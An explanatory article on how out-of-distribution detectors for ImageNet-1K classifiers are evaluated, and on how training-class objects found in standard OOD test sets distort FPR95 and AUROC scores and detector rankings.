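# Training-class objects in out-of-distribution test sets

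## How out-of-distribution detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging images that show nothing from the classes an image classifier learned in training. Researchers test a detector on two collections of images. One comes from the training classes, called in-distribution (ID) classes. The other should contain no ID objects, so each image in it that the detector accepts as ID counts as an error. This scoring is unfair when the second collection does contain ID objects, a common problem called ID contamination. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found ID objects in more than half of the images sampled from some standard test sets.

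### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier has a fixed list of answers. For an image $x$ the network computes one number per class, a logit $z_k(x)$, and a function called softmax converts the $K$ logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The list of classes has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier has to assign all of the probability to known classes. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%, and so do logits of −6, −9 and −10. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

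A food classifier that receives a user's selfie should refuse it instead of naming a dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives this example and one with more at stake, in which a driving system encounters an object it has never seen and should hand control back to the human.

The usual remedy leaves the classifier alone and adds a detector on top. The detector computes a score $S(x)$, which should be high for familiar images, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

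$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{accept as ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{reject as OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

Developers commonly set $\tau$ so that 95% of ID images pass. Depending on the application, a system that rejects an image may call a person, steer towards a safe state or give no answer.

### Two ways to compute the score

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class:

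$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Confidence can still work as a detection score despite the noise experiment, because a detector only needs unfamiliar images to score lower than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on pictures of scenes from another dataset. Its average confidence on the scenes was 72%, which is far too high if taken literally, but most CIFAR-10 images scored higher, and the detector told the two sets apart well. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) has been the standard baseline ever since.

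The Mahalanobis score ignores the probabilities and looks inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the features $h(x)$, the list of numbers that the network holds just before it computes the logits. They run the training images through the network, average the features of each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$, and pool the scatter around those means into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A new image then scores by its distance to the nearest class mean:

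$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance so that a deviation counts for little in directions where training images vary a lot. The minus sign makes near images score high. Lee and colleagues use the features because softmax can assign high confidence to an image that is far from all the training data, as long as it falls well to one side of the boundary between two classes.

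Bitterwolf and colleagues divide the detectors they test into those that use only the logits and those that also use the features.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Published comparisons mostly report two numbers. One is FPR95, the share of OOD-labelled images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID test images. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". ID is the positive class, so an accepted OOD image is a false positive.

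AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD-labelled images accepted at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel more usefully describe the area as the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD-labelled one.

Ten invented images are enough to work out both.

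| Collection | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.71, 0.52 |
| OOD-labelled | 0.81, 0.60, 0.44, 0.37, 0.25 |

For FPR95, the threshold must be low enough to accept at least 95% of the ID images. Accepting four of the five would give only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.52 to accept all five. Two of the five OOD-labelled images, which score 0.81 and 0.60, are also accepted at that threshold, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

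AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one ID image and one OOD-labelled image, in which the ID image has the higher score. There are 25 pairs here. The ID images at 0.98, 0.93 and 0.88 score higher than all five OOD-labelled images. The ID image at 0.71 scores higher than every OOD-labelled image except the one at 0.81, and the ID image at 0.52 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%.

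A detector that scored images at random would have an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%, and real detectors can do worse. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) tested the Mahalanobis score on photographs of plants, using a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and reported an AUROC of 46% and an FPR95 of 96%, compared with 88% and 64% for MSP. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which used a much stronger network, lists variants of the Mahalanobis score among the best of 21 detectors. A result therefore depends on both the score and the network, and is weak evidence about the score alone.

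FPR95 means something different when OOD, rather than ID, is the positive class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark package, treats OOD as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### ImageNet and WordNet

Most of the disputed test sets are used with one ID dataset, ImageNet-1K, which *ICONIC-444* (2026) calls the default for this research. ImageNet-1K covers 1,000 classes that the organisers of a yearly competition picked from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets called synsets and arranges them in a hierarchy. For example, "swan" sits under "aquatic bird", which sits under "bird", then "vertebrate", then "animal". By 2014, ImageNet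 held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The full collection is now usually called ImageNet-21K.

The 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K were chosen so that none is a broader category that includes another. The roughly 20,000 other classes in ImageNet-21K may include, or be included in, any of those 1,000 or each other. For example, ImageNet-21K has both "chair" and "furniture", and a photograph of a chair may have either label. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal".

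Each picture also has only one label, even if it shows several objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. They didn't ask what else the picture showed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet-1K validation images and found objects of several ImageNet-1K classes in 33.3% of them. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, which are all ImageNet-1K classes.

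The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A pedestrian is therefore not an ID object, but the pedestrian's T-shirt is, so a picture of a pedestrian may not fall outside the listed classes.

### Assembling a test set

Hendrycks and Gimpel took their OOD images from datasets others had built for other purposes. Later researchers mostly did the same, but checked the class names. In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues state the rule that the OOD dataset's labels should not overlap with the ID dataset's.

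Huang and Li assembled four OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K from existing datasets. From iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, they chose 110 plant classes "not present in ImageNet-1k" and drew 10,000 images at random. From each of two scene collections, SUN and Places, they chose 50 categories also absent from ImageNet-1K and again drew 10,000 images. For SUN, they chose only nature categories, such as forest and iceberg, because they knew that other categories overlapped. They used all 5,640 images of patterns in the fourth dataset, Textures. They made their selections carefully but by class, so every image in a chosen class counted as OOD. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) still uses all four sets and describes the scene images as free of overlap with the ID categories.

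Another common source is ImageNet-21K with the 1,000 ID classes removed. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark this way. They started from a version of ImageNet-21K that Ridnik and colleagues had cut to about 11,000 classes by dropping the rare ones. After removing the ImageNet-1K classes, they chose two groups of 1,000 classes from the rest, an "easy" group far in meaning from the ID classes and a "hard" group close to them. Here too, an image's class determines whether it is labeled OOD. A class that isn't on the ID list may still include pictures of objects that are, such as a photograph of a chair in the class "furniture".

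Contamination is harder to avoid when there are many ID classes, because a picture is more likely to contain one of 1,000 things than one of 50. Huang and Li trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17% to 77%. They attributed the rise to the difficulty of the task, which is surely a large part of the cause. Contamination could also contribute, and their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

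### New classes and new appearances

Researchers draw OOD images from ImageNet-21K, despite its tangled labels and the many other photographs available, because they distinguish between two kinds of change in the data. Under semantic shift, the test set and the training set have no classes in common. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the look of the images changes, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given a drawing of a dog or a blurred photograph of one. The distribution of images, $P(x)$, then changes, but the distribution of labels given an image, $P(y \mid x)$, does not.

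Most OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift, meaning classes absent from the training data, so a blurred photo of a dog still counts as in-distribution if dogs are a training class. In some fields, such as medical imaging, a cautious system might instead reject any image unlike its training data.

A test set from a different source than the training data usually changes both the classes and the style of the images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give Places against ImageNet as an example. Places has new classes, but it also shows whole scenes where ImageNet mostly shows objects. A detector could do well on Places just by reacting to the style. ImageNet-21K images were collected through the same process as ImageNet-1K images, so their style differs less. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, chose ImageNet-21K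 for this reason, and then had to remove ID contamination by hand.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark comes from open-set recognition, in which a system must classify images of known classes correctly and recognise images that belong to none of them. This field overlaps almost completely with OOD detection, and Wang and colleagues found that methods which do well in one tend to do well in the other. The two differ mainly in their testing conventions. Open-set researchers traditionally split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown, while OOD researchers take the unknown images from other datasets. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra outlier images, which OOD researchers allow. These differences don't matter for contamination, because both fields need test images that contain no known class.

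### The assumption behind the label

Formal statements of the task, such as the one Zhang and colleagues give for their benchmark, assign each test image $x$ one true label $y$, and the detector must decide whether $y$ is among the ID classes. A photograph of several objects has no single true label, and the name of the class it came from identifies only one of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues state that the scoring requires that no ID class appear in an OOD test image, "not even in the background".

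One example is a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges behind it. *Orange* is an ImageNet-1K class, but flying fox is not. A Vision Transformer, the stronger of the two networks compared, recognised the oranges with a confidence above its threshold of 38%, and the test counted this as a mistake. The weaker network, a ResNet-50, misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the test counted this as a correct rejection.

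## What manual inspection found in the ImageNet test sets

The photograph of the flying fox and the oranges comes from one of eleven test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected by eye. They drew 400 images at random from each set and counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They left out the images they could not decide about and computed the share of ID images among the rest:

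$$p = \frac{\text{ID}}{\text{ID} + \text{OOD}}$$

| Test set | Source of the images | Share showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 categories of scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species on iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from ImageNet's 2010 competition | 26.9% |
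| Textures | Photographs of 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| Textures without four patterns | The same, with 43 kinds | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, a general photo collection | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant classes on iNaturalist | 2.5% |

SSB-easy and SSB-hard are the two halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. SSB-easy's classes are supposed to be far in meaning from the ID classes, but about half of its images show an ID object.

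### Sampling error and undecided images

A sample of 400 pins down these shares only roughly. For a share $p$ among $n$ images, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For Species this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

so the share in the whole set probably lies between 52% and 62%. The margin is about 4 points for a share of 20% and about 1.5 points for the iNaturalist plants. Margins of this size cannot close the gap between the top and the bottom of the table, but they make the order of neighbouring sets doubtful. SSB-hard and C-OOD, for example, could easily be the other way round. For Places and Species, "more than half" is a safe description. For SSB-easy it is only the best guess, because the interval around 53.4% includes 50%.

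The undecided images add more uncertainty, probably more than the paper reports. Bitterwolf and colleagues put them at no more than 6.7% of any sample, with Places having the highest share. But they also report that 2,715 clean images remained from the eleven samples, and given the shares in the table, a 6.7% limit would have left at least 2,750.

Their detailed results allow a better estimate of how many images were left out. They list many error rates for each cleaned set, and each rate is a whole number of images divided by the size of the set, so we can work out the size from the rates. The cleaned SSB-easy set has 151 images. If these make up 46.6% of the images the team decided on, the team decided on 324, found ID objects in 173, and left out 76, or 19% of the sample. The same calculation gives between 10% and 19% for SSB-hard, C-OOD, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSet. The 6.7% limit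 roughly fits the other six sets.

The undecided images matter most for SSB-easy. If all 76 were clean, its contamination would be 43%, and if all of them showed ID objects, it would be 62%. Contamination is high either way, but the 53.4% in the table looks more exact than it is. All five sets with many undecided images are made from ImageNet classes, where the boundary between classes often depends on how they are defined.

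### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways ID objects get into a test set. In categorical contamination, a test class is the same as an ID class or a subset of one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In incidental contamination, the test class doesn't overlap with any ID class, but an ID object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

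They give examples of categorical overlap from most of the sets:

| Test set | Class in the test set | ID class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | cornfield | corn |
| Places | lagoon | seashore, lakeshore |
| Textures | honeycombed | honeycomb |
| ImageNet-O | analytical balance | scale |
| ImageNet-O | pickle | cucumber |
| SSB | rainbow lorikeet | lorikeet |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | king vulture | vulture |
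| C-OOD | orange tree | orange |
| 360OpenSet | organ pipe | organ |

Some of these overlaps are indisputable. A king vulture is a vulture, so a classifier that labels it "vulture" is correct. Others depend on how one interprets the class names. A pickle is a cucumber preserved in vinegar, but a reasonable person could consider it a different thing, and an orange tree without fruit is hard to call an orange.

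Incidental contamination is more varied. The ID object may be in the background, like the oranges behind the flying fox, or a prominent part of the scene. Pictures in the class "table knife" sometimes include a plate, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Sometimes one object belongs to both an ID class and an OOD class. Images in the Textures class "striped" often show a zebra's stripes, so "striped" and "zebra" are both correct.

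The two kinds of contamination need different repairs. Someone who knows both lists of classes can remove categorical contamination by deleting whole classes. Incidental contamination doesn't show up in the class lists, so someone has to look at the images to find it.

For a few classes, it would be sensible to delete the whole class even though its name does not overlap with any ID class. For example, most pictures in the Places class "underwater" show a coral reef or a scuba diver, which are both ID classes.

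The audit gives one combined share for each set and does not separate out the categorical part, so for most of the sets it is unknown how much deleting classes would help. Textures is the exception, because the team counted it with and without its overlapping classes.

### Places and Textures

The version of Places that Bitterwolf's team examined has 9,822 images, all from the 50 categories that Huang and Li had picked as absent from ImageNet-1K. A check of the names could easily have missed the overlap. "Hayfield", "cornfield", "lagoon" and "ocean" are not on ImageNet's list, but pictures of these places consist largely of hay, corn, seashore and lakeshore, which are on it. ImageNet-1K is mostly a list of objects, and a person who compares it with a list of scenes may well overlook the few landscapes in it.

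Scene photographs are also prone to incidental contamination because they show whatever objects are in the scene, and the 1,000 ID classes include many objects found outdoors. In another of the paper's examples, the only ID object on an empty desert road is a roadside pole.

The audit did not include SUN, the other scene set from Huang and Li, who describe SUN and Places as having "similar concept coverage". Restricting SUN to nature categories probably keeps out some man-made objects but would not keep out a shoreline. SUN may therefore contain training-class objects too, but the 59.5% figure was measured only on Places.

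Huang and Li used every class in Textures. The dataset was made for research on recognising textures, and its labels name a pattern, such as "striped" or "bubbly", but not the object that has it. An image can therefore show an object from any ID class.

Four of the 47 patterns overlap with ID classes by name: bubbly (bubble), honeycombed (honeycomb), cobwebbed (spider web) and spiralled (spiral). The researchers who made OpenImage-O noticed this and dropped all four before using Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found an ID object in 20.0% of the images from the remaining 43 patterns, compared with 25.6% for the full set. Those 43 patterns contain about 91% of the images, so their ID images make up about 18% of the original total, or roughly 70% of all the ID images in the full set. For this set, at least, comparing class lists would have missed most of the ID images.

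### Why iNaturalist produced both a clean set and a contaminated one

Species and the iNaturalist plants both come from iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify photographs of living things. More than half of the Species images show an ID object, but only one in forty plant images does.

How carefully the names were checked does not explain the difference, since the candidates for Species were compared with the longer list. Species was meant to test classifiers trained on all of ImageNet-21K, so it includes only species, 1,316 in total, that are not among the roughly 21,000 classes in ImageNet-21K. Because ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, the resulting 700,000 images should have been OOD for ImageNet-1K as well.

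A species can be missing from a list of class names even though one of the classes includes it. The largest of the ten groups in Species is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a class called "mushroom". An obscure mushroom has no entry under its own name, but a classifier that labels it "mushroom" is correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of the other species were in-distribution too. The check on names could even make this worse, since it removes the species that ImageNet lists individually and keeps those that it covers only under a broader name.

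Few of the plant images contain training-class objects because ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes, whereas it has about 400 animal classes and several kinds of fungus. This explanation is an inference that the audit did not test, but a comparison with Places supports it. Huang and Li made both sets in the same way, yet 2.5% of the plant images contained training-class objects, compared with 59.5% of the Places images. The subject of the pictures must account for most of that gap. People who photograph a plant to identify it also tend to fill the frame with it, which probably helps keep other objects out.

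Many individual species in the Species dataset are usable. When Bitterwolf's team later assembled a clean test set of 64 classes, they took 35 from Species after inspecting the images.

OpenImage-O, the other nearly clean set, has a much wider range of subjects. Its 17,632 images come from the test portion of Open Images, a large collection of photographs with several labels each. Its builders had people inspect the images and keep those they judged to be OOD. This is slower than choosing classes from a list, but it can catch ID objects such as a pole, a plate or a zebra. Even so, 4.9% of the images in the audit's sample still showed an ID object, compared with 20% to 60% in most of the other sets. The difference is a fair but rough indication of how much human inspection helps, because the sets also differ in their subjects.

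### Sets made from ImageNet classes

Six of the eleven sets use ImageNet classes other than the ID ones. They differ in how those classes were selected.

ImageNet-1K-OOD contains 50,000 images from 1,000 classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K, excluding those on the ID list. C-OOD is part of a general framework for testing detectors, and its images also come from ImageNet-21K, after filtering the classes. 360OpenSet contains 15,000 images from the 360 classes that were on the ImageNet competition's 2010 list but not on its 2012 list, which became ImageNet-1K. In 2010, these classes were alternatives to one another and to many of today's ID classes, but the two lists were not designed to be mutually exclusive, so "organ pipe" from 2010 overlaps with "organ" from 2012.

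Removing the 1,000 ID classes from ImageNet-21K still leaves the classes above and below them in the WordNet hierarchy. A dataset builder can also delete every ancestor and descendant of an ID class, but Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that even this is not enough, because WordNet does not record every overlap. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any dog breed, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ID class. WordNet arranges words by meaning, and "police dog" describes a dog's job, which a photograph may not show. "Alley cat" has the same problem with ImageNet-1K's cats.

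Incidental objects add to this, since each ImageNet picture has only one label. In each of the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, between 20% and 53% of the images are ID, and the sixth set, 360OpenSet, falls in the same range.

### The confidence filter in ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O is unusual because its builders used a classifier to choose the images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wanted a hard test made of unaltered photographs. They objected that earlier OOD sets were too easy, since a detector could often reject the images by crude visual differences alone. So they looked for photographs of things outside the classifier's training classes that it would confidently assign to one of those classes. Their examples include *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not an ImageNet-1K class but looks a lot like the triceratops class.

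To build the set, they downloaded the full ImageNet collection and deleted the ImageNet-1K classes. They then ran a ResNet-50 over the remaining images and kept those it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. Finally, they selected 2,000 clear, good-quality images by hand.

Hendrycks and colleagues knew that many photographs contain objects of more than one class. They had graduate students select the images, and the students memorised the classes and spent several months on this set and a companion set. Even so, Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 20.2% of their sample, which they attribute to overlapping classes and insufficient filtering for incidental objects.

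The confidence filter may have made the students' job harder. It keeps images that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence. The builders wanted images in which the model misclassifies an unfamiliar object as a known one, but the filter also keeps images that do contain a known object.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 candidate images contain an ID object, and that the classifier is confident on 40 of those 100 and on 90 of the 900 clean images. The filter then keeps 130 images, of which 40 (31%) contain an ID object, up from 10% before filtering. The share rises whenever the classifier is confident on a larger fraction of the contaminated images than of the clean ones, as any reasonably good classifier should be.

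This is an inference, and no published test of it has turned up. ImageNet-O's final contamination rate of 20.2% is the lowest of the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, but it cannot settle the question, because the students may have removed more ID images than the filter let in. Measuring the filter's own effect would require inspecting one random sample of the candidates from before the confidence step and another from after it, with no selection by hand.

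Bitterwolf's team also applied a stricter standard than the one the set was designed for. Hendrycks and colleagues defined ID by a subset of 200 ImageNet-1K classes and tested classifiers on those 200, but Bitterwolf's team counted objects from all 1,000. That is the right standard for the many later experiments that treat all of ImageNet-1K as ID. Under the original rules, though, an object from one of the other 800 classes would not make an image ID. Some of the 20.2% could come from this change alone, but the team did not report how much.

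### How far to trust one team's count

All of these shares rest on the judgement of one small group, who had some reason to find contamination because they were about to publish a replacement for the sets they were criticising. However, they ignored doubtful images instead of counting them as ID, and they published their cleaned samples, so anyone can check which images they kept.

Careful annotators can disagree about whether an image contains an ID object. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, annotators re-examined 474 ImageNet validation images that an earlier project had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class. They found a valid ID object in 197 of them (42%), confirmed 205 as OOD, and could not settle the other 72. They had more help than the earlier project's annotators, including reverse image search, descriptions written by a language model, and a list of the ID classes that people most often confuse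 with the original label.

The 42% disagreement rate almost certainly doesn't apply to the audit, whose results would be unreliable if it did. The 474 images behind that rate are about 1% of the validation set and were grouped together because someone had already found them impossible to place. Most pictures of a hayfield or a king vulture are easier to classify. The comparison does show that an experienced annotator can overlook or fail to recognise an ID object when there are 1,000 classes to keep in mind. Such mistakes would make the audit's shares too low, while others, such as a strict reader counting pickles as cucumbers, would make them too high.

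The main result would hold even if the inspectors had made a fair number of mistakes. They found ID objects in 228 of the 400 Species images (57.0%), and at least 29 of those findings would have to be wrong to bring the share below half. The contrast between the sets is even more reliable, because the same people applied the same standard to the plant images and found almost no ID objects. Exact figures, such as the 38.2% for C-OOD, are less certain because about one in seven images in that sample was undecided.

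Later papers that repeat the finding do not make it more certain. *ICONIC-444*, for example, lists categorical and incidental contamination among the known faults of the ImageNet test sets and gives the same hayfield and plane examples, but it cites the 2023 audit for them and reports no new count.

The shares also hold only for ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. A photograph of a honeycomb is contamination when "honeycomb" is an ID class, but it is a valid OOD image for a classifier trained on only ten classes of animals and vehicles. The shares don't measure how prominent the ID objects are. An image filled by a vulture and an image with a pole at the edge of the road each count once, although a classifier is far more likely to react to the vulture.

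Inspecting a random sample of images shows roughly how many in the whole set are contaminated, but it identifies only the contaminated images in the sample. Researchers inspected 400 Places images and estimated that about six in ten images in the full set show an ID object, but they did not learn which of the other 9,400 or so do.

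## How contamination changes a score, by calculation

The error in a detector's score depends on both the share of contaminated images in the test set and how often the detector accepts those images, which varies between detectors.

### FPR95 as a weighted average

Take a test set of $N$ images labelled OOD, of which a share $p$ show an ID object. Let $f$ be the share of the clean images that the detector accepts, which is the false positive rate the test is supposed to measure. Let $a$ be the share of the contaminated images that it accepts. The detector then accepts $(1-p)Nf$ clean images and $pNa$ contaminated ones. The test counts them all as errors, so dividing by $N$ gives the observed rate:

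$$\text{FPR}_{\text{obs}} = (1-p)f + pa$$

Subtracting the true rate $f$ leaves the distortion:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{obs}} - f = p(a - f)$$

This calculation holds for any detector, and it explains why good detectors usually lose the most from contamination. A detector that accepts familiar objects and rejects unfamiliar ones has a high $a$ and a low $f$, so the difference between them is large. If a detector cannot distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, $a = f$ and its score is correct.

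Occasionally $a$ is lower than $f$, and contamination makes the detector look better than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues list one such case on Species. With a ConvNeXt-B network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the energy score, another detector computed from the logits, accepted 86.2% of the whole sample but 90.7% of its clean images.

A larger test set does not remove the error caused by contamination. As *Fi-ImageNet-1k* points out, the standard error of a measured FPR95 is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ images, or half a percentage point for 10,000. In its experiments on 14 other test sets, the average FPR95 over 1,000 random subsets of 655 images was always within 0.13 points of the figure for the full set. But if the full set is contaminated, the subsets are too, and their average will be close to the same distorted figure.

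### Counting the errors on Species

Bitterwolf and colleagues report FPR95 on each sample of 400 images before and after cleaning. Their Species sample has 228 contaminated and 172 clean images, with none undecided, so the published percentages convert exactly into counts.

These are the counts for two detectors on the same network, a Vision Transformer called ViT-B-224 that its developers had pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

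| Species images | Number | Mahalanobis accepts | MSP accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 172 | 28 (16.3%) | 70 (40.7%) |
| Showing an ID object | 228 | 170 (74.6%) | 195 (85.5%) |
| All | 400 | 198 (49.5%) | 265 (66.2%) |

Of the 198 images counted as errors for the Mahalanobis score, 170 (86%) show an ID object, as do 195 of the 265 (74%) for MSP. The true false positive rate of the Mahalanobis score is about a third of the observed rate.

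The contamination also makes the difference between the detectors look smaller. Mahalanobis leads MSP by 24.4 points on the clean images but by only 16.7 on the full sample. Although 172 images is a small sample, sampling error cannot account for the larger lead, because the 95% margins are about 5.5 points for Mahalanobis and 7.3 for MSP.

Mahalanobis has the observed lead because MSP accepts 67 more images than it does. Of these, 42 are clean. Dividing 42 by 172 gives the true lead of 24.4 points, but dividing it by 400 gives only 10.5. The other 25 images show an ID object and add 6.25 points to the observed lead. Those points should not count in Mahalanobis's favor, because it gains them by rejecting more images that it should have accepted.

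Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that contamination puts better models at a disadvantage because they are more likely to recognise the ID objects. That fits the flying fox and the oranges, where the stronger network recognised the fruit, but not this pair of detectors, since the better one accepts fewer of the contaminated images. Contamination shrinks Mahalanobis's lead here only because that lead is smaller on the contaminated images than on the clean ones.

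### When the ranking reverses

Contamination can also make the better detector look worse. Let detector B be better than detector A on clean images, so that $f_B < f_A$. B has the higher observed FPR95 if

$$(1-p)f_B + pa_B > (1-p)f_A + pa_A$$

which rearranges to

$$p(a_B - a_A) > (1-p)(f_A - f_B)$$

In other words, the additional contaminated images that B accepts must outnumber the additional clean images that A accepts. A reversal therefore requires B to be better at recognising ID objects as well as at rejecting everything else. Where it is, the contaminated share has to exceed

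$$p^* = \frac{f_A - f_B}{(f_A - f_B) + (a_B - a_A)}$$

Suppose A accepts 30% of clean images and 60% of contaminated ones, while B accepts 25% and 80%. B is better on both counts, but the threshold is 5/(5 + 20), so B looks worse on any test set with more than 20% contamination.

On Species, with MSP as A and Mahalanobis as B, the left side of the condition is negative because MSP accepts more of the contaminated images, so the ranking holds. Mahalanobis's lead on the clean images was large enough that the ranking would have held even if it had accepted all 228 contaminated images. Its total would then have been 256, still below MSP's 265. A true lead of less than 19 points could have disappeared, because MSP rejected 33 contaminated images that a competitor could have accepted, and 33 is 19% of the 172 clean images.

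The same network does produce a small reversal with KL-Matching, a score that compares the predicted probabilities with the typical pattern for each class. KL-Matching accepts 66 of the clean images, four fewer than MSP, but 210 of the contaminated ones, 15 more than MSP. Its observed FPR95 is therefore higher, at 69.0% against 66.2%. A difference of four images is too small to establish that KL-Matching is the better detector, but the arithmetic is the same for larger differences.

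### The same calculation for AUROC

When AUROC compares a random ID image with a random OOD-labelled one, the second is clean with probability $1-p$, and the ID image then scores higher with probability $A$, the true AUROC. With probability $p$ it shows an ID object. Call the probability that the ID image scores higher in that case $C$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{obs}} = (1-p)A + pC$$

*ICONIC-444* describes contamination as artificially deflating AUROC, which is right whenever $C$ is smaller than $A$.

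The value of $C$ depends on how contaminated images score compared with the ordinary ID images in the test. If the two groups score alike, a random member of one beats a random member of the other half the time, so $C = 1/2$ and

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{obs}} = (1-p)A + \frac{p}{2}$$

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derived this formula for a different field with the same problem. Biologists may know that some proteins have a certain function, but the rest are a mixture of proteins that lack it and proteins that nobody has successfully tested. Researchers often treat the whole mixture as negative, much as OOD researchers treat every image in a contaminated set as OOD.

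Their proof works with the curve itself. Let $t(\eta)$ be the share of ID images accepted when the detector accepts a share $\eta$ of the clean OOD images. If contaminated images score like ID images, the observed false positive rate is $p\,t(\eta) + (1-p)\eta$, and the area under the observed curve is

$$\int_0^1 t(\eta)\,\big(p\,t'(\eta) + 1 - p\big)\,d\eta = \frac{p}{2} + (1-p)A$$

The first term is $p/2$ because $t$ rises from 0 to 1, which makes the integral of $t\,t'$ equal to one half.

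If every detector scores the contaminated images like ordinary ID images, contamination pulls each AUROC towards 50% by the same factor and cannot change the ranking. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) gives the related result that one can optimise AUC without knowing how much of the data is corrupted. FPR95 rankings do not change either, because every detector accepts 95% of the contaminated images. Rankings can reverse only when detectors differ in how they treat the contaminated images relative to ordinary ID images.

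Jain and colleagues also cover contamination in the other direction, where some of the images labelled ID are really OOD. If a share $q$ of the ID test images are, and they score like the other OOD images, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{2} + (1-p-q)\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The effect is much smaller for ImageNet-1K. The annotators for *Fi-ImageNet-1k* confirmed 655 of the 50,000 validation images (1.3%) as OOD. On an otherwise clean test, these images would lower a perfect AUROC to about 99.3%.

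### Limits for an ideal detector

Imagine a detector that rejects every clean OOD image and treats an ID object in a contaminated image just as it treats one in an ordinary ID image. It has $f = 0$, $A = 1$, $a = 0.95$ and $C = 1/2$, so its observed scores are

$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,p \qquad\qquad \text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

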